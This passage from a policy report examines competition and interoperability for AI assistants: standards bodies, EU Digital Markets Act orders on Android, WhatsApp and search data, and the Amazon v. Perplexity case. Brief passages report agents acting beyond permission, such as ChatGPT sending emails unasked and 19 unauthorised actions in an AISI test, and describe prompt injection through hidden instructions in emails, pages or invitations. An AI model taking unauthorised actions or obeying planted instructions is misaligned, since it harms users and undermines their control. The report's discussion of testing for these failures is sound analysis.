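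Narrower IETF work has gone further. A group on finding agents and learning what they offer was active by October 2026, according to the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026). Flanagan (2026) describes two other groups in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*. One is developing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, though it does not try to enforce their wishes. The other is working on how automated visitors can prove their identity to websites. Flanagan finds less duplication between the IETF and the W3C than their many AI projects might suggest.

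**The W3C.** In 2025 engineers from Google and Microsoft began developing WebMCP in a W3C community group. It would let a web page offer functions to an agent in the browser, so the agent would not have to work out which buttons to press. Anyone can join a community group for free, but its drafts are not W3C standards.

In early 2026 NIST started an initiative on agent standards, asked the public for information about agent security, and published a concept paper on how agents should prove their identity and authority. NIST mostly supports standards that industry writes, so it has influence but can't order companies to adopt a protocol.

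The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI has defined the term "AI agent" and published ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how organisations manage AI. These help buyers and auditors, but they don't specify how an assistant connects to an outside service such as an airline. An ISO standard typically takes about three years to develop, longer than MCP has existed.

### Packing committees and setting the pace

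A firm can sway a standard by paying for committee seats when a few votes decide the outcome. In 2007 Microsoft wanted ISO/IEC to approve its Office file format. About twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined Sweden's committee just before its vote. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing help if they took part and voted yes. Sweden's standards institute annulled the vote because one company had voted more than once. The format failed that year's international ballot, but a revised version passed in 2008.

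The AAIF is harder to capture this way because each Platinum member has one seat, but a group of them could still act together. All eight sell AI or use a lot of it, so they might agree to reject a rule that would help users but hurt all of them, such as one that makes it easy to leave any assistant.

A company can also ship a feature first and let developers get used to it, as Anthropic did when it added tool search to its own software instead of to MCP. OpenAI went further by donating Open Responses to the AAIF in October 2026. OpenAI based this common format for requests to AI models on its own interface. Deutscher points out that developers can therefore move easily between OpenAI and any provider that adopts the format.

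Open Responses is partly a concession by OpenAI, since it has more developers to lose than most of its rivals. But OpenAI already supports the design, while others have to rewrite their interfaces or add a second one. If OpenAI adds a popular feature next year, its competitors may have to copy it before any committee has discussed it.

*How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* argues that a large company captures a standard by capturing the developers who use it. It can do this by hosting their agents, as OpenAI and Google do, or by supplying the equipment on which everyone tests. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The future of AI is community driven and open* (2026) reports that the chip maker Nvidia joined the foundation's board and promised $4 million over three years so that the foundation's projects could test software on real AI chips. Nvidia also wrote the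 reference version of software that assigns AI chips to tasks through an interface meant for every manufacturer's chips. The projects gain equipment they might not otherwise afford, but they may notice problems on Nvidia's chips sooner than on its rivals'.

### How Google controlled an open Android

Google bought Android in 2005 and published its code, which any phone maker can use and change without paying. The code did not include Google's Play Store, Maps or YouTube apps. To get them, a manufacturer had to agree by contract to install Google's whole set of apps and make some of Google's services the default.

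In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for three practices:

- Manufacturers that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google's search app and its Chrome browser.
- Google paid some large manufacturers and mobile operators to install no search service except its own.
- Manufacturers that wanted Google's apps could not sell even one device running a version of Android that Google had not approved.

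Google's ban on unapproved versions of Android did the most to make the open licence useless to a rival. A manufacturer could legally copy Android, but would then lose Google's apps on all its other phones. Amazon had built its own version, Fire OS, and the Commission found that Google's contracts had kept several large manufacturers from selling devices that ran it.

The contracts worked because Google's closed services were hard to replace. Many other companies' apps depend on Google's map data or on Google Play Services, a closed program that handles tasks such as notifications. If a rival copies only the open code, many popular apps won't work properly on its phones. Amazon's own phone, released in 2014 without Google's services, sold badly.

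Huawei's experience also suggests that Google's services mattered more than Android's code. In 2019, US trade restrictions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use Android's open code, but its sales outside China fell steeply. In China, where phones don't come with Google's services and local companies supply alternatives, Huawei remained a leading brand. The comparison is imperfect because the United States also cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips in 2020.

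In September 2022 the EU's General Court upheld most of the Commission's decision but rejected the part about payments for exclusivity and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In June 2025 Advocate General Juliane Kokott, an adviser to that court, recommended dismissing the appeal, which was still pending in December 2025.

Google changed its terms while the case continued. European users now see a screen for choosing a search service and a browser, and manufacturers can install rival apps without losing the Play Store. Google began charging manufacturers for apps it had bundled. Yet it still handled about nine in ten European searches in 2025, and in 2026 the Commission separately ordered Google to open Android to rival AI assistants. By the time regulators act, people may have grown used to the dominant product.

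A company with the leading assistant could copy this strategy without changing MCP. It might let United reach its users only if United also used the company's payment system and stayed off a rival's assistant. United would probably refuse today because it can reach its passengers in many other ways, but it might accept if most of them booked through that assistant.

### The Kubernetes argument

Jim Zemlin, who runs the Linux Foundation, thinks one company's version of a standard could become the default without causing harm. His example is Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many computers. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* quotes a TechCrunch interview in which he said its success showed that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control". Zemlin also expects a standard open-source framework for agents to emerge within three to five years, according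 to TechTarget's *CNCF Kubernetes AI program faces scrutiny from IT analysts*.

Google created Kubernetes and in 2015 gave it to the newly founded CNCF, another part of the Linux Foundation. Kubernetes beat competing systems such as Docker Swarm, but it did not make Google dominant. Amazon and Microsoft sell their own Kubernetes services and have larger cloud businesses than Google. A customer can therefore leave Google and keep using Kubernetes.

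Google created both Kubernetes and the modern Android business, so the company's character can't explain the difference between the two cases. Kubernetes works without any closed Google service, the CNCF owns the Kubernetes name, and Google's largest competitors had the engineers to maintain their own versions. Android phone makers, by contrast, had no good substitute for the Play Store.

MCP resembles Kubernetes, because anyone can write a complete implementation and several very large companies have done so. The assistants that use it are more like Android phones, because a leading assistant comes with its maker's model, its stored knowledge of the user and perhaps a default place on a phone, none of which is part of the standard. Zemlin's argument is convincing for the protocol but weak for the products built on it. It is also hard to say what winning on merit means if an assistant is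 faster because its maker runs the tools beside its own model.

### Which safeguards have worked

Free licences let others continue developing a standard if its owner misbehaves. Redis, which makes widely used database software, tightened its licence in March 2024. Within about a week, Amazon, Google and others had backed Valkey, a free copy of the older version, at the Linux Foundation. Redis offered an open licence again the following year. MCP's Apache licence would allow the same response, although assistants and services would have to switch to the new version together. The licence's patent terms are less certain than the W3C's, because Apache 2.0 was written mainly for people who reuse code, not for those who build their own version from a specification.

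Requiring independent implementations stops one company's program from becoming the standard by default. The W3C normally expects at least two before it approves a feature. In 2010 it stopped work on Web SQL, a way for web pages to store data, because every browser that supported it used the same database program. The rule can block a bad standard, but it can't make anyone pay for a second implementation, as the shrinking number of browser engines shows.

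Conformance tests check whether products follow a specification. ITOps Times reports a speaker's view that such tests were a key reason Kubernetes became a standard. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project grades the software kits that developers use, and its *SDK Tiers* requires top-tier kits to support every feature that is not experimental. In August 2026, the kit for the programming language PHP passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, mostly because of login problems. MCP's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* explains that the kit stayed in the lowest tier because it needed 80% to move up.

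It matters who runs the tests. Google controlled Android's compatibility tests and used them, along with its contracts, to keep unapproved versions of Android out of the market. And even if a software development kit passes every MCP test, the assistant that uses it can still always recommend its own maker's partners.

Public bodies could represent people who don't sell AI. National laboratories and government agencies had joined the AAIF by May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026), and NIST had joined by October. But NIST is an associate member and can't vote. MCP maintainer seats belong to individuals, so a NIST engineer could hold one, but only with the existing maintainers' approval. There is little evidence so far that public members have changed any decision about agent standards.

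Purchasing rules have a longer record. Faveri and colleagues list them among the incentives governments can use to influence companies without a direct order. In 2005 Massachusetts decided its agencies should save documents in OpenDocument, a format that Microsoft Office did not support. Microsoft put its own format through the standards bodies, which led to the dispute in Sweden, and Massachusetts accepted that format in 2007. Two years later Microsoft added OpenDocument to Office. Customers got more choice, but Microsoft also had its own format recognized as an official standard.

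Governments can also choose the wrong standard. From 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy network equipment that supported a set of international standards called OSI. Most buyers preferred the internet's protocols, which already worked, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. Requiring agencies to buy only assistants that support MCP would avoid that mistake but change little, because the leading assistants already support it. Agencies could gain more by requiring suppliers to let staff move an assistant's stored history to a competitor.

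## Can the law make dominant platforms admit rival assistants?

Regulators can legally order a platform to admit rival assistants, as the European Commission ordered Meta and Google to do in the summer of 2026. But both companies have appealed, and Google will help decide which assistants get the most useful kinds of access. Such rules can also leave users without some features. Apple has kept its new Siri AI off European iPhones because it won't open the same features to rivals on the Commission's terms.

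### What the Digital Markets Act demands

The Android order of July 16, 2026 applies Article 6(7) of the DMA, which covers the operating systems the Commission has designated, including Android and Apple's iOS. If the operating system owner's services can use a feature of the phone, competing services must be able to use it too, free of charge and with equally good results.

The duty is to treat all assistants equally. If Gemini can read the traveller's United booking on her screen, Google must let her own assistant read it too. A company can therefore comply by giving a feature to every assistant or by giving it to none, including its own.

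As an exception, a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its operating system, as long as it can justify them. Much of the argument about Android and Siri is over how much this exception allows.

The Commission used specification proceedings, in which it spells out what a gatekeeper must do to comply. These took less than six months, whereas ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, according to Bruegel (2026). Specification proceedings can't end in a fine, but they produce a binding order. If Google ignored it, the Commission could open a separate case and fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

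### The eleven Android features

The European Commission groups the features by what they let an assistant do. Google may demand certification for five of them and must open the other six to any app.

| Function | Feature | What an assistant can do with it | Certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being called up | Home button | Open when the user holds the button down | No |
| | Wake word | Respond to a spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
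| Seeing context | Ambient data | Use live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| | Stored app data | Search the data of many apps in one place | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Acting | Structured integration | Ask another app to do a task that the app offers | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Work an app in a separate window by imitating a user | Yes |
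| | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Using resources | Android's built-in models | Run tasks on models such as Google's Gemini Nano | No |
| | Its own models | Run them on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Without certification, the traveller's assistant could still hear her ask to change her flight, but it might not be able to search her email for the ticket number or use United's app.

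The order binds Google but not United. Under structured integration, each company decides which tasks its app offers to assistants, so United could offer none. Amazon has sued Perplexity over a separate question, whether a company can stop an assistant from using its service as a person would.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an article on a competition law blog, lists 13 features in the Commission's April draft and 12 in the final order. The final order dropped "proactive suggestions" as a separate feature, though rivals can offer their own suggestions under context-aware intelligence. The Commission's list has 11 features because it puts access to Gmail, Maps and other Google apps under structured integration, while the article counts integration with Google's own services separately.

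The order also deals with some familiar ways of making access useless. Google can't add unnecessary steps, like the setting WhatsApp users must find to connect with other messengers. Nor can it reserve the features for the phone's default assistant. The features must work on Android devices from every manufacturer. When Google improves one of the 11 features for its own services, rivals must get the improvement at the same time. Article 6(7) would also apply to an entirely new feature, but the Commission might need further proceedings to settle the details.

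The main dates are:

- **February 1, 2027:** Google publishes draft certification terms for comment.
- **May 1, 2027:** Google publishes the final terms and starts taking applications, each of which must get an answer within four weeks.
- **August 1, 2027:** This is the last date for almost all the changes, which will come with Android 18.
- **August 1, 2028:** Phones must be able to listen for several assistants' wake words at once.

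The April draft had set deadlines in early 2027. Owners of older phones may wait even longer, because many Android phones get new versions of the operating system late or not at all.

### Who decides which assistants are safe

*Keeping the Gate* argues that certification gives Google back some of the control that the Commission set out to remove. The five restricted features are most of what an assistant needs to understand its user and act for her, so they matter most to a rival. Google will write the detailed criteria, approve any independent certifiers and choose the body that hears appeals. It can revoke a certificate, and can suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could seriously harm users. The order does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

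The criteria are vague. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but neither phrase gives applicants a number to meet. The gatekeeper also writes the first draft of the criteria, whereas the FCC published the criteria for telephone equipment.

The article also finds the order inconsistent with the Commission's March 2025 order to Apple on connecting watches, headphones and other devices to iPhones. In that order, the Commission refused to let the gatekeeper decide who could benefit from Article 6(7). It also held that the exception protects a system's integrity, and that legislators had considered and rejected security and privacy as further grounds. The article suggests that the Commission now sees AI agents as a different kind of risk. That would be a sensible distinction, since an AI agent, unlike headphones,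 could spend its user's money.

Google's discretion has limits. The conditions must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google can't add commercial ones. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) points out that Google's own services have to meet them too. Users can also opt out of certification for a particular assistant on their own phone. Google could still write conditions that Gemini passes easily, because Google's engineers designed both.

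Outsiders will find it harder to check Google's compliance under the final order than they would have under the draft. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final order requires this only for the last report on each feature, unless the Commission requests more. For some features, the draft also required Google to open a particular API, while the final order requires only the result. Rivals can test a named API themselves, but the Commission may have to run its own comparisons to show that two assistants work equally well. However, Google can't satisfy a rule about results by offering an API that works badly.

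### The security objection

Google objected on the day of the decision, in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*. In August, two of its Android security executives made the case in more detail in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). They write that tens of millions of people already use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android every day. These apps run in "sandboxes" that isolate them from the rest of the phone. Manufacturers vet assistants before giving them deeper access.

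That arrangement is safer than opening everything to everyone, but it lets the manufacturer choose the assistant, and even a popular app can't do everything on the phone that Gemini can.

Kleidermacher and Liderman's best point is that any app could ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen without needing a certificate, which is what makers of malicious software want. The Commission declined to restrict this access because Google's own services already have it, but Google may ask again for restrictions. Users must still consent, and privacy and cybersecurity law still applies. But as Bologa says, someone may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation and still be unable to judge whether it will keep the recording safe. The division between open and restricted features is also hard to defend, because an assistant may need a certificate to search stored emails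 but not to read the same emails on the screen.

The opt-out has a similar weakness, because a scammer who persuades a victim to install a fake assistant could also persuade them to switch off the certification requirement. Removing the opt-out would protect such people but leave the certifiers with the final say over every assistant. A waiting period might stop a scammer who needs the victim to act during a phone call, though Google would have to show that the delay was necessary.

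Kleidermacher and Liderman also complain that independent certifiers could admit assistants without any oversight by Google. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the powers that *Keeping the Gate* describes, which include approving the certifiers and revoking certificates. Several of the twelve security experts who signed Google's post work for companies that test or certify products, so they know the subject but may also gain from stricter certification.

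AI agents themselves pose a real danger, because they can obey instructions hidden in emails or web pages and can also act without permission when there is no attacker. Bologa cites a researcher who told ChatGPT to "continue" and found that it had sent emails without explicit permission. She also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute that recorded 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately weakened the safeguards, so the test does not show how an ordinary phone assistant would behave.

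But Gemini has these weaknesses too, so the risk is a reason to test every assistant with deep access rather than admit only the platform's own. Bologa proposes giving each one, including Google's, the same tests, such as a meeting invitation with hidden instructions or a calendar permission that the user has withdrawn.

A short calculation shows what such trials could prove. If an assistant fails a fraction p of the time, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is

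(1 − p)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of passing all 300 trials is about 5%, so a perfect score is good evidence only that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A computer could run that many well within the four weeks allowed, but attackers will invent tricks that the trials did not include.

Privacy can also suffer when a platform stays closed. Privacy International's *Interoperability, Privacy, and the Limits of the Digital Markets Act* argues that platforms with little competition can get away with tracking their users, though it accepts that opening them creates risks of its own. Null and Slover (2026), in *Digital Competition and Data Security Are Critical Complements, Not Rivals*, agree that forced data sharing can harm privacy, but think careful rules can deal with the problem. An assistant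 that processed everything on the phone might suit a cautious user better than Gemini, but it would need access to her calendar to compete.

### Siri AI and the cost to users

In its response to the Android draft, Apple (2026) raised many of the same security concerns and proposed a different design. Rival assistants would send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, and the agent would decide what they could see and do. Apple also accused the Commission of letting competitors use on-device models for free when those models had cost billions of dollars to develop. The final order is narrower than Apple feared, since it covers only models that come with Android and that Google already offers to other developers. Still, free access reduces the reward for building new features. Under Baumol and Willig's pricing rule for telephone networks, rivals would have had to compensate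 Google for its lost profit.

The Android order doesn't apply to Apple, but Article 6(7) does. On June 8, 2026, Apple announced that Siri AI, its new assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) says the company had offered to build its intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, and introduce it over 18 months while Siri AI was already available, an offer the Commission refused.

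The Commission says Apple could not produce a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and asked for an exemption instead, which was "not an option" (MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe* (2026)). It also called the delay Apple's "conscious decision", as Techopedia reports, and pointed out that nothing in the DMA prohibits a launch.

The two accounts overlap more than either side admits. Apple did propose a way to let rivals in, but its timetable would have given Siri AI a head start of up to 18 months, which is incompatible with equal treatment. The intermediary resembles the protective device that AT&T once required between its network and other companies' equipment. The intermediary might well stop some attacks, but it would also let Apple decide what a rival could do, unless Siri AI had to go through it on the same terms.

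Apple's plan to offer Siri AI on European Macs weakens its security argument. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* notes that the Mac is a relatively unrestricted system, where other companies' AI software already runs. Apple could reply that people carry their phones everywhere and keep more personal information on them.

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, held "constructive" talks about the dispute on June 30, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*. But Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones on October 6. Rahmoune (2026), in *Siri AI sur iPhone*, interprets the delay as an attempt to frustrate consumers into pressuring Brussels.

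That reading is plausible. Suppose Siri AI would earn Apple 10 a year in Europe, and opening the same features to rivals would cost it 4 a year in engineering and lost business. Apple would still earn 6 a year by launching on the Commission's terms, but refusing could make sense as a bargaining move. If a one-year delay had an even chance of winning an exemption worth 4 a year, the expected gain would be 2 a year, and Apple would recover the lost 6 after three years of sales. Other countries might also copy the terms Europe accepts, and Japan already has a similar law for phone operating systems. But Apple may sincerely put the cost of a security disaster far above 4, in which case it would refuse even without hope of better terms.

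So mandates can deprive users of features. Without Article 6(7), European iPhone owners would almost certainly have had Siri AI at the same time as Americans. Past delays suggest that the loss may be temporary. Apple first withheld its AI features from European iPhones in October 2024 and released them there in April 2025 (The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Still, users lose the features now, while the benefit, a real choice of assistants, would come later and is less certain.

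For the moment, assistants on European iPhones are equal only because none has the deep access that Siri AI would have had. Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026) argues that Google could most easily comply in the same way, by removing Gemini's special access in Europe. This seems less likely, because Apple withheld something Europeans had never had, whereas Google would have to take away features people already use and would weaken Gemini while trying to catch up with ChatGPT. Google could more easily hold back features it has not yet released.

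### WhatsApp and the price of admission

Article 6(7) covers operating systems and virtual assistants, so companies that offered an assistant inside WhatsApp could not rely on it. The Commission had to use ordinary competition law, which forbids dominant firms from abusing their position.

In October 2025 Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's service for businesses to bar companies whose main product was a general-purpose assistant, starting January 15, 2026. An airline could still run a chatbot to answer its passengers, but ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had to leave, while Meta's own assistant stayed. Meta argued that the excluded assistants put a heavy load on a system it had built for businesses to talk to customers, and that people could find them in app stores and on the web.

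Meta's second argument is strong when applied to OpenAI, which has more than a billion users without relying on WhatsApp. It is weaker for small companies such as Luzia, a Spanish firm whose assistant began on WhatsApp. Luzia's users did not have to install anything, and many might not switch to a separate app.

Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy in December 2025, and the Commission opened its own investigation. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rivals in Europe for a year for roughly 5 to 13 cents per message, depending on the country. A user who received ten replies a day would cost an assistant company about €15 to €40 a month. That is more than most users would pay, and Meta pays no outside company such a fee for Meta AI. A high enough price can exclude rivals as effectively as a ban, which is why Article 6(7) requires access to be free.

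On June 9, 2026, the Commission issued an interim order requiring Meta to restore rivals' access while the investigation continued. It can issue such an order when a firm appears to have broken competition law and waiting could cause serious and irreparable damage to competition. It rarely does so, and had last issued one in an antitrust case in 2019, against the chip maker Broadcom. Meta has appealed the 2026 order.

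The case for acting early is that a mistaken order would be easier to undo than a mistaken delay. If the Commission turns out to be wrong, Meta will have carried some unwanted traffic and lost some fees. If the Commission had waited for a final decision and Meta turned out to be wrong, the small companies might have closed by then, and WhatsApp's users might have grown used to Meta AI. But interim orders also let a regulator act on evidence it has not fully tested, and Meta may persuade the court that the order was unnecessary because rivals could reach users in other ways.

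### Search data

A good assistant also needs to find current information, and Google has the best record of what people search for and which results they choose. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires it to share such data with competing search engines. Google's earlier offer left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had entered over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a smaller search engine, said this removed about 99% of queries. Small search engines most need help with rare queries, because they see so few of them. These queries are also the most likely to identify someone, since they may contain a name, an address or an unusual illness.

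The Commission's second order of July 16 is meant to give rivals more of this data without exposing the people it came from. AI chatbots with search functions may apply, and Google must share the same data it uses to improve its own search, anonymised in several layers and at a price set by a formula. Before sharing, Google may check whether a company poses a serious security or privacy risk, and the Commission may change the anonymisation rules if an independent evaluation finds problems. Sharing must start in January 2027, before the Android changes, so it will provide an earlier test of the Commission's approach.

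Google says the order would expose private searches to unfamiliar companies without users' knowledge or consent. This objection is stronger than its complaint about Android. Users choose to install an assistant and can remove it, but they don't choose to have their old searches included in a shared dataset and can't take the data back once another company has it.

Google has appealed both orders to the EU's General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It argues that the orders undermine privacy and security, and that Android is already open to other services (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026)). An appeal does not by itself suspend an order, so Google's deadlines stand unless the court decides otherwise. The same court took about four years to rule on the 2018 Android fine.

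### Defaults and the American remedy

US law reached Google's assistant through a case about search. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally used contracts to protect its position in search. By the time he chose a remedy in September 2025, AI had changed the market. Mehta wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades. This made him cautious about drastic measures, and he refused to make Google sell Chrome. But he also wanted to stop Google from using the same kind of contracts to win the market for AI assistants.

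At a hearing in April 2025, a Google executive testified that the company had begun paying Samsung to install Gemini on its phones. A Perplexity executive testified that Motorola had wanted to make Perplexity's assistant the default on its phones, but that its contract with Google prevented this.

Under Mehta's judgment, Google can't make exclusive deals for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. It can't require phone makers to install Gemini to get the Play Store, or stop them from also offering a rival's AI product. It can still pay for Gemini to be the default, but Mehta later limited such contracts to one year so that rivals can bid regularly. Google must also give qualified competitors, which can include AI companies, some of its search index and data on how people use its results. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department cross-appealed in February.

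The American and European remedies give rival assistants different kinds of access to phones. In the United States, Motorola can now choose Perplexity as its default, but an assistant that a user installs herself has no right to the features that Gemini uses. In the EU, the assistant she chooses will get those features, but manufacturers can still sell the default position, and Google can afford to pay more for it than most companies. A company that wanted its assistant to reach as many people as possible would need both protections, and no country has yet given assistants both.

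### What the first months can show

Some evidence will arrive before users notice any change. Google's draft terms in February 2027 will show whether certification depends on tests that an outside company can run itself, and whether Gemini must actually pass them. After May 1, the number of assistants that apply and Google's reasons for rejecting any will show how it uses its discretion. The search data programme should show by then whether AI companies think the data is worth its price.

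People may not use the new access. Rival assistants may also gain users in 2027 because they have improved, so a rise in their share would be weak evidence on its own that the order worked. The best test would compare Android phones in the EU with Android phones elsewhere, which would serve as a control group like the one in Viard's study of toll-free numbers. For example, if rivals' share rose from 20% to 32% in the EU and from 20% to 27% in similar countries outside it, the order might explain about 5 of the 12 percentage points. iPhones would make a poor comparison as long as European ones lack Siri AI.

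Even a result near zero would be hard to interpret. Europeans might be happy with Gemini, or they might have tried a rival and found that United's app blocked it from changing a flight. The security question will take longer to settle, because a first year with few incidents could mean that the safeguards work or only that too few people have installed rival assistants for criminals to target them.

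## Can an assistant work on a platform that does not want it?

Often it can, because an AI agent can operate a website much as a person does, without the owner's help. In August 2026 a US appeals court made it harder for websites to treat this as hacking. But its ruling covered only one design of assistant, and another ruling has since let Amazon pursue anti-hacking claims. Websites can also block agents or ban them in their terms of use, and the largest sites are in the best position to do so.

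### Interoperability without permission

An open protocol such as MCP works only if the service chooses to support it. Agents have two ways around that.

An agent can use the same web pages people use. Suppose the traveller opens a browser with a built-in agent on her laptop and logs in to United's website. The agent sends a screenshot of the page to an AI model, which chooses an action, such as clicking "Change flight". The browser clicks the button, and the agent repeats the process with each new page until it has changed the flight. Older programs followed a fixed script and failed when a site moved a button, but a model can look for the button in its new place.

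An agent can also translate between formats. If an airline labels a departure time "dep_dt" and a calendar labels it "start", a model can match the two labels and write a short program to convert one format into the other. That program can then run thousands of times without the model.

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, call the result "universal interoperability". They argue that agents make connections cheap to build, because models do work that once took engineers weeks, and almost impossible to prevent, because a good enough agent can use any page that a person can. A dominant firm would then gain little by refusing to offer an API. In the compatibility model, agents would raise θ without the large firm's consent.

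Their main evidence is WebArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks on realistic copies of websites. The best score rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%. This is good evidence that agents can operate ordinary websites, but not that agents are hard to block, because WebArena's sites don't try to block them.

Marro and Torr concede several drawbacks. A malicious page can trick an agent into revealing a password. A model may match the wrong fields or leave one out, and nobody may notice until the records are wrong. A small change to a page can break a connection in ways that are hard to trace. Many websites also forbid automated access in their terms. Users may also replace their dependence on a platform with dependence on the company that makes their agent.

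Marro and Torr think engineers and lawmakers can manage these problems. They propose that each agent carry a signed document listing what it may do, and that separate software check every action against it. But they also want agents to respect websites' fees, usage limits and contracts. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that platforms can no longer stay closed, because an agent that respects contracts has to leave when a contract bans it.

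### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity in late 2024 to keep its shopping agents off Amazon's store. Perplexity agreed but began sending agents there again when it released its Comet browser, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Perplexity declined to label visits by the Assistant, Comet's optional agent, in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them.

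Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4, 2025. It accused the company of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for someone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

On March 9, 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued, reasoning that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's (FindLaw). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the ban before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

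At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that users might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers (Stockopedia). But on August 4 the three-judge panel, which included Tung, lifted the injunction. It held that the user enters Amazon's computers and the Assistant is only a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" them.

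The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals just for using an AI browser. They were not persuaded that Amazon would suffer serious harm without the ban. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not find shoppers the best price or product, but the court considered this argument weak and abstract.

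Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The appeal had depended on what those servers did, so a proven error about them could change the outcome.

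By December 3 a court had allowed anti-hacking claims by Amazon, probably those in the amended complaint, to go ahead. Amazon still has to prove them. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, called the ruling "dangerous", arguing that the CFAA was not meant to criminalise customers for using a new tool on their own accounts (EPIC's *Bloomberg Law: Amazon Ruling Gives Online Retailers a Boost* (2026)).

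### How the assistant's design decided the appeal

The August ruling depended on which computer communicated with Amazon. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Comet runs on the user's own computer and that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to click. On the evidence before the court, only the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon.

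Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same appeals court decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's accounts on several social networks. With its users' permission, it caused promotional messages to be sent on Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held it liable under the CFAA because users' permission was not enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. But Power Ventures' systems dealt with Facebook directly, so the court assumed that the company had accessed Facebook's computers.

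| Product | What communicates with the website | Position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | The company's own systems | Liable (2016) |
| BrandTotal's browser extension | The user's browser; the extension collects data it has already received | Not "access", according to a district court (2022) |
| Comet's Assistant | The user's browser, on instructions from Perplexity's servers | Claim unlikely to succeed on the evidence in August 2026 |
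| Meta's Muse | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Undecided |

Muse is therefore closer to Power Ventures than to Comet. The judges also left open whether a more autonomous agent would be treated differently. An agent that restocked a user's kitchen every month without being asked might seem more like the company's shopper than the user's tool.

The ruling also left Perplexity open to other kinds of claim. The judges noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ Labs, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn. hiQ won an important appeal under the CFAA, but a district court then found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

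Terms of service also put customers at risk. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, she may also be the one breaking its rules, a possibility the law professor Eric Goldman raises in comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Amazon is unlikely to want to sue its own shoppers, but the threat of losing an account could be enough to deter them.

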